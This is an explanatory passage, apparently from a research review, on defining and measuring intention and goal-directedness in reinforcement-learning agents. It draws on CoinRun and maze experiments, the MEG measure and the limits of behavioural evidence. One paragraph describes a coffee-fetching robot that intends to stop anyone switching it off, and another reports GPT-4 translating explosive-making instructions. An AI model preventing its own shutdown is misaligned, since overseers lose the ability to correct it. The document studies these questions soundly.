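Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if a different action would be just as good for the agent, were the same outcome guaranteed to happen anyway.

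In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

An experimenter usually can't observe how good an action is for a trained agent. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition, in which the experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and departs from its default behaviour only when that is strictly better.

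They apply this version to CoinRun. The standard agent still runs to the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when a coin is in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

The first verdict fits the other evidence that coins have little or no influence on the standard agent. The second is less secure, because a reflex of approaching any visible coin would also make the agent change direction. Also, a coin directly in front of the agent is easy to get but not guaranteed, since the agent could still walk away.

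Awarding the coin's 10 points at the start and letting the level continue would be closer to a guarantee. But a frozen network without memory cannot detect points that do not appear on the screen, which is also why outcome devaluation fails on it. Its behavior would not change, so even a perfect coin collector's pursuit of coins would wrongly count as unintended under the definition.

If the behavioural version is taken literally, a frozen network can never count as having an intention. The definition requires the policy to change, and a frozen network's mapping from frames to actions stays the same. Ward and colleagues apply it more loosely and treat different actions as a sign of a different policy.

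An agent can also act differently for reasons other than the guarantee, as Ward and colleagues' test of GPT-4 shows. The model translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive. On a naive reading of the definition, the model had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have changed what the model understood about the text, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Similarly, putting something new on the screen in a game to signal a guarantee may change the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the guarantee.

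### The end of the level and surplus keys

The same definition could help with two outcomes that Ward and colleagues did not consider. To test whether a CoinRun agent intends to reach the end of the level, experimenters could start it in the middle of a level with an end wall on each side, a clear path to the left and many saws to the right. An agent that intends to reach an end should go left, while one that follows a rule of going right should go right.

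The left path has to be strictly better than the right one, because an agent with no preference between the two ends might go right out of habit. Going left would be more informative than going right, as in the left-end levels.

For surplus keys, experimenters could add a magnet that brings every key in the maze to the agent within 20 steps, wherever it goes. An agent whose goal is only to have the keys should go straight to the chests, while one acting on reflex would still head towards any key in view. The keys must stay visible until they arrive, because removing them would remove the reflex's trigger. As with the crowbar, the agent would first have to learn what magnets do, using objects other than keys.

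If the agent let the magnet collect the keys, it would count as having intended to get them, but that would not show whether it wanted them for their own sake, because Ward and colleagues deliberately count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. Their coffee-fetching robot, for example, also intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. To find out whether the agent wants the keys themselves, experimenters could instead teach it that a certain signal means every chest will open by itself. An agent that wants keys only for opening chests would then have no reason to collect them.

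On Ward and colleagues' account, an agent's intentions depend on what it believes its actions cause. An agent that wrongly expects surplus keys to be useful therefore intends to get them, just like one that values keys for themselves. The behavioural version is applied without examining those beliefs, so experimenters cannot use it to tell which of the two agents they have.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

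In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does, allowing for different levels of competence. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

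Imagine simplified CoinRun levels where an agent makes a single choice between left and right, and always goes right:

| Where the end of the level is | Score for reaching the end | Score for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

The measure can therefore distinguish between two possible goals if the levels vary enough. But it compares each goal only with random behaviour, not with a habit. An agent that follows a fixed rule of going right gets the maximum score for going right, and so does an agent whose goal is to be on the right.

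MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where the agent has to avoid a cliff. They note that the score depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers and can change when the environment does. They suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour across such changes while a spurious one would not, but leave this to future work.

They also prove that an intermediate outcome can look like a goal in itself. If an agent's choices affect the final outcome only through a certain step, its goal-directedness score for that step must be at least as high as its score for the final outcome. In keys and chests, the agent's moves affect the reward through visits to chests as well as through keys, so the result does not apply to keys alone. If each key opened a distant chest automatically, the result would apply, and the agent would have to score at least as high for keys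 as for chests.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, first measures an agent's influence over an outcome as the difference between the outcome's probability when the agent does its best to bring it about and when the agent does its best to avoid it. It then uses an intention quotient to rate how intentional the agent's behaviour looks, with values near 1 indicating strong evidence of intention. Arghal and colleagues compare a language model's moves with the shortest path to an assigned goal, which measures how well the model pursues that goal rather than which goal it has.

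Brown and Young try to predict their maze agents' choices from the agents' training history. Their method describes an agent by a few hidden quantities and simulates how training would change them, an idea that comes partly from models of associative learning in psychology. It predicts the agents' preferences between new objects well, but the quantities could represent either how much an agent values a feature or how strongly that feature triggers movement towards it.

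*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even an agent that only reacts can have intentions, if we consider its policy together with the environment where it learned that policy. On this view, one could argue that the CoinRun agent runs right in order to get the coin, because training rewarded getting the coin. Ward and colleagues conclude the opposite because they look at what the agent responds to now.

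### What behaviour alone cannot decide

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments. Some uncertainty remains even under this strong assumption, and it is unclear whether the game-playing agents have such a model.

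Behaviour can still be strong evidence against a particular habit. Success on a level that requires a detour, for example, would count against a rule of always going right. A more complicated rule could explain any finite set of results, but such a rule becomes less plausible as the agent succeeds at more kinds of detour, because the network would need more and more separate responses.

More tests do not help in the same way with outdated values. Suppose two frozen networks have identical action probabilities in every possible frame. Both steer towards the end of the level, but one does so because it predicts reward there, while the other predicts no reward at all. Any behavioural definition of goal-directedness applies to both networks or to neither, because their behaviour is the same.

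MacDermott and colleagues plan to apply their measure to a network's internal states as well as to outcomes in the environment. This could show whether an agent's actions follow an internal prediction of reward, but experimenters would still have to edit that prediction to find out whether it controls the actions.
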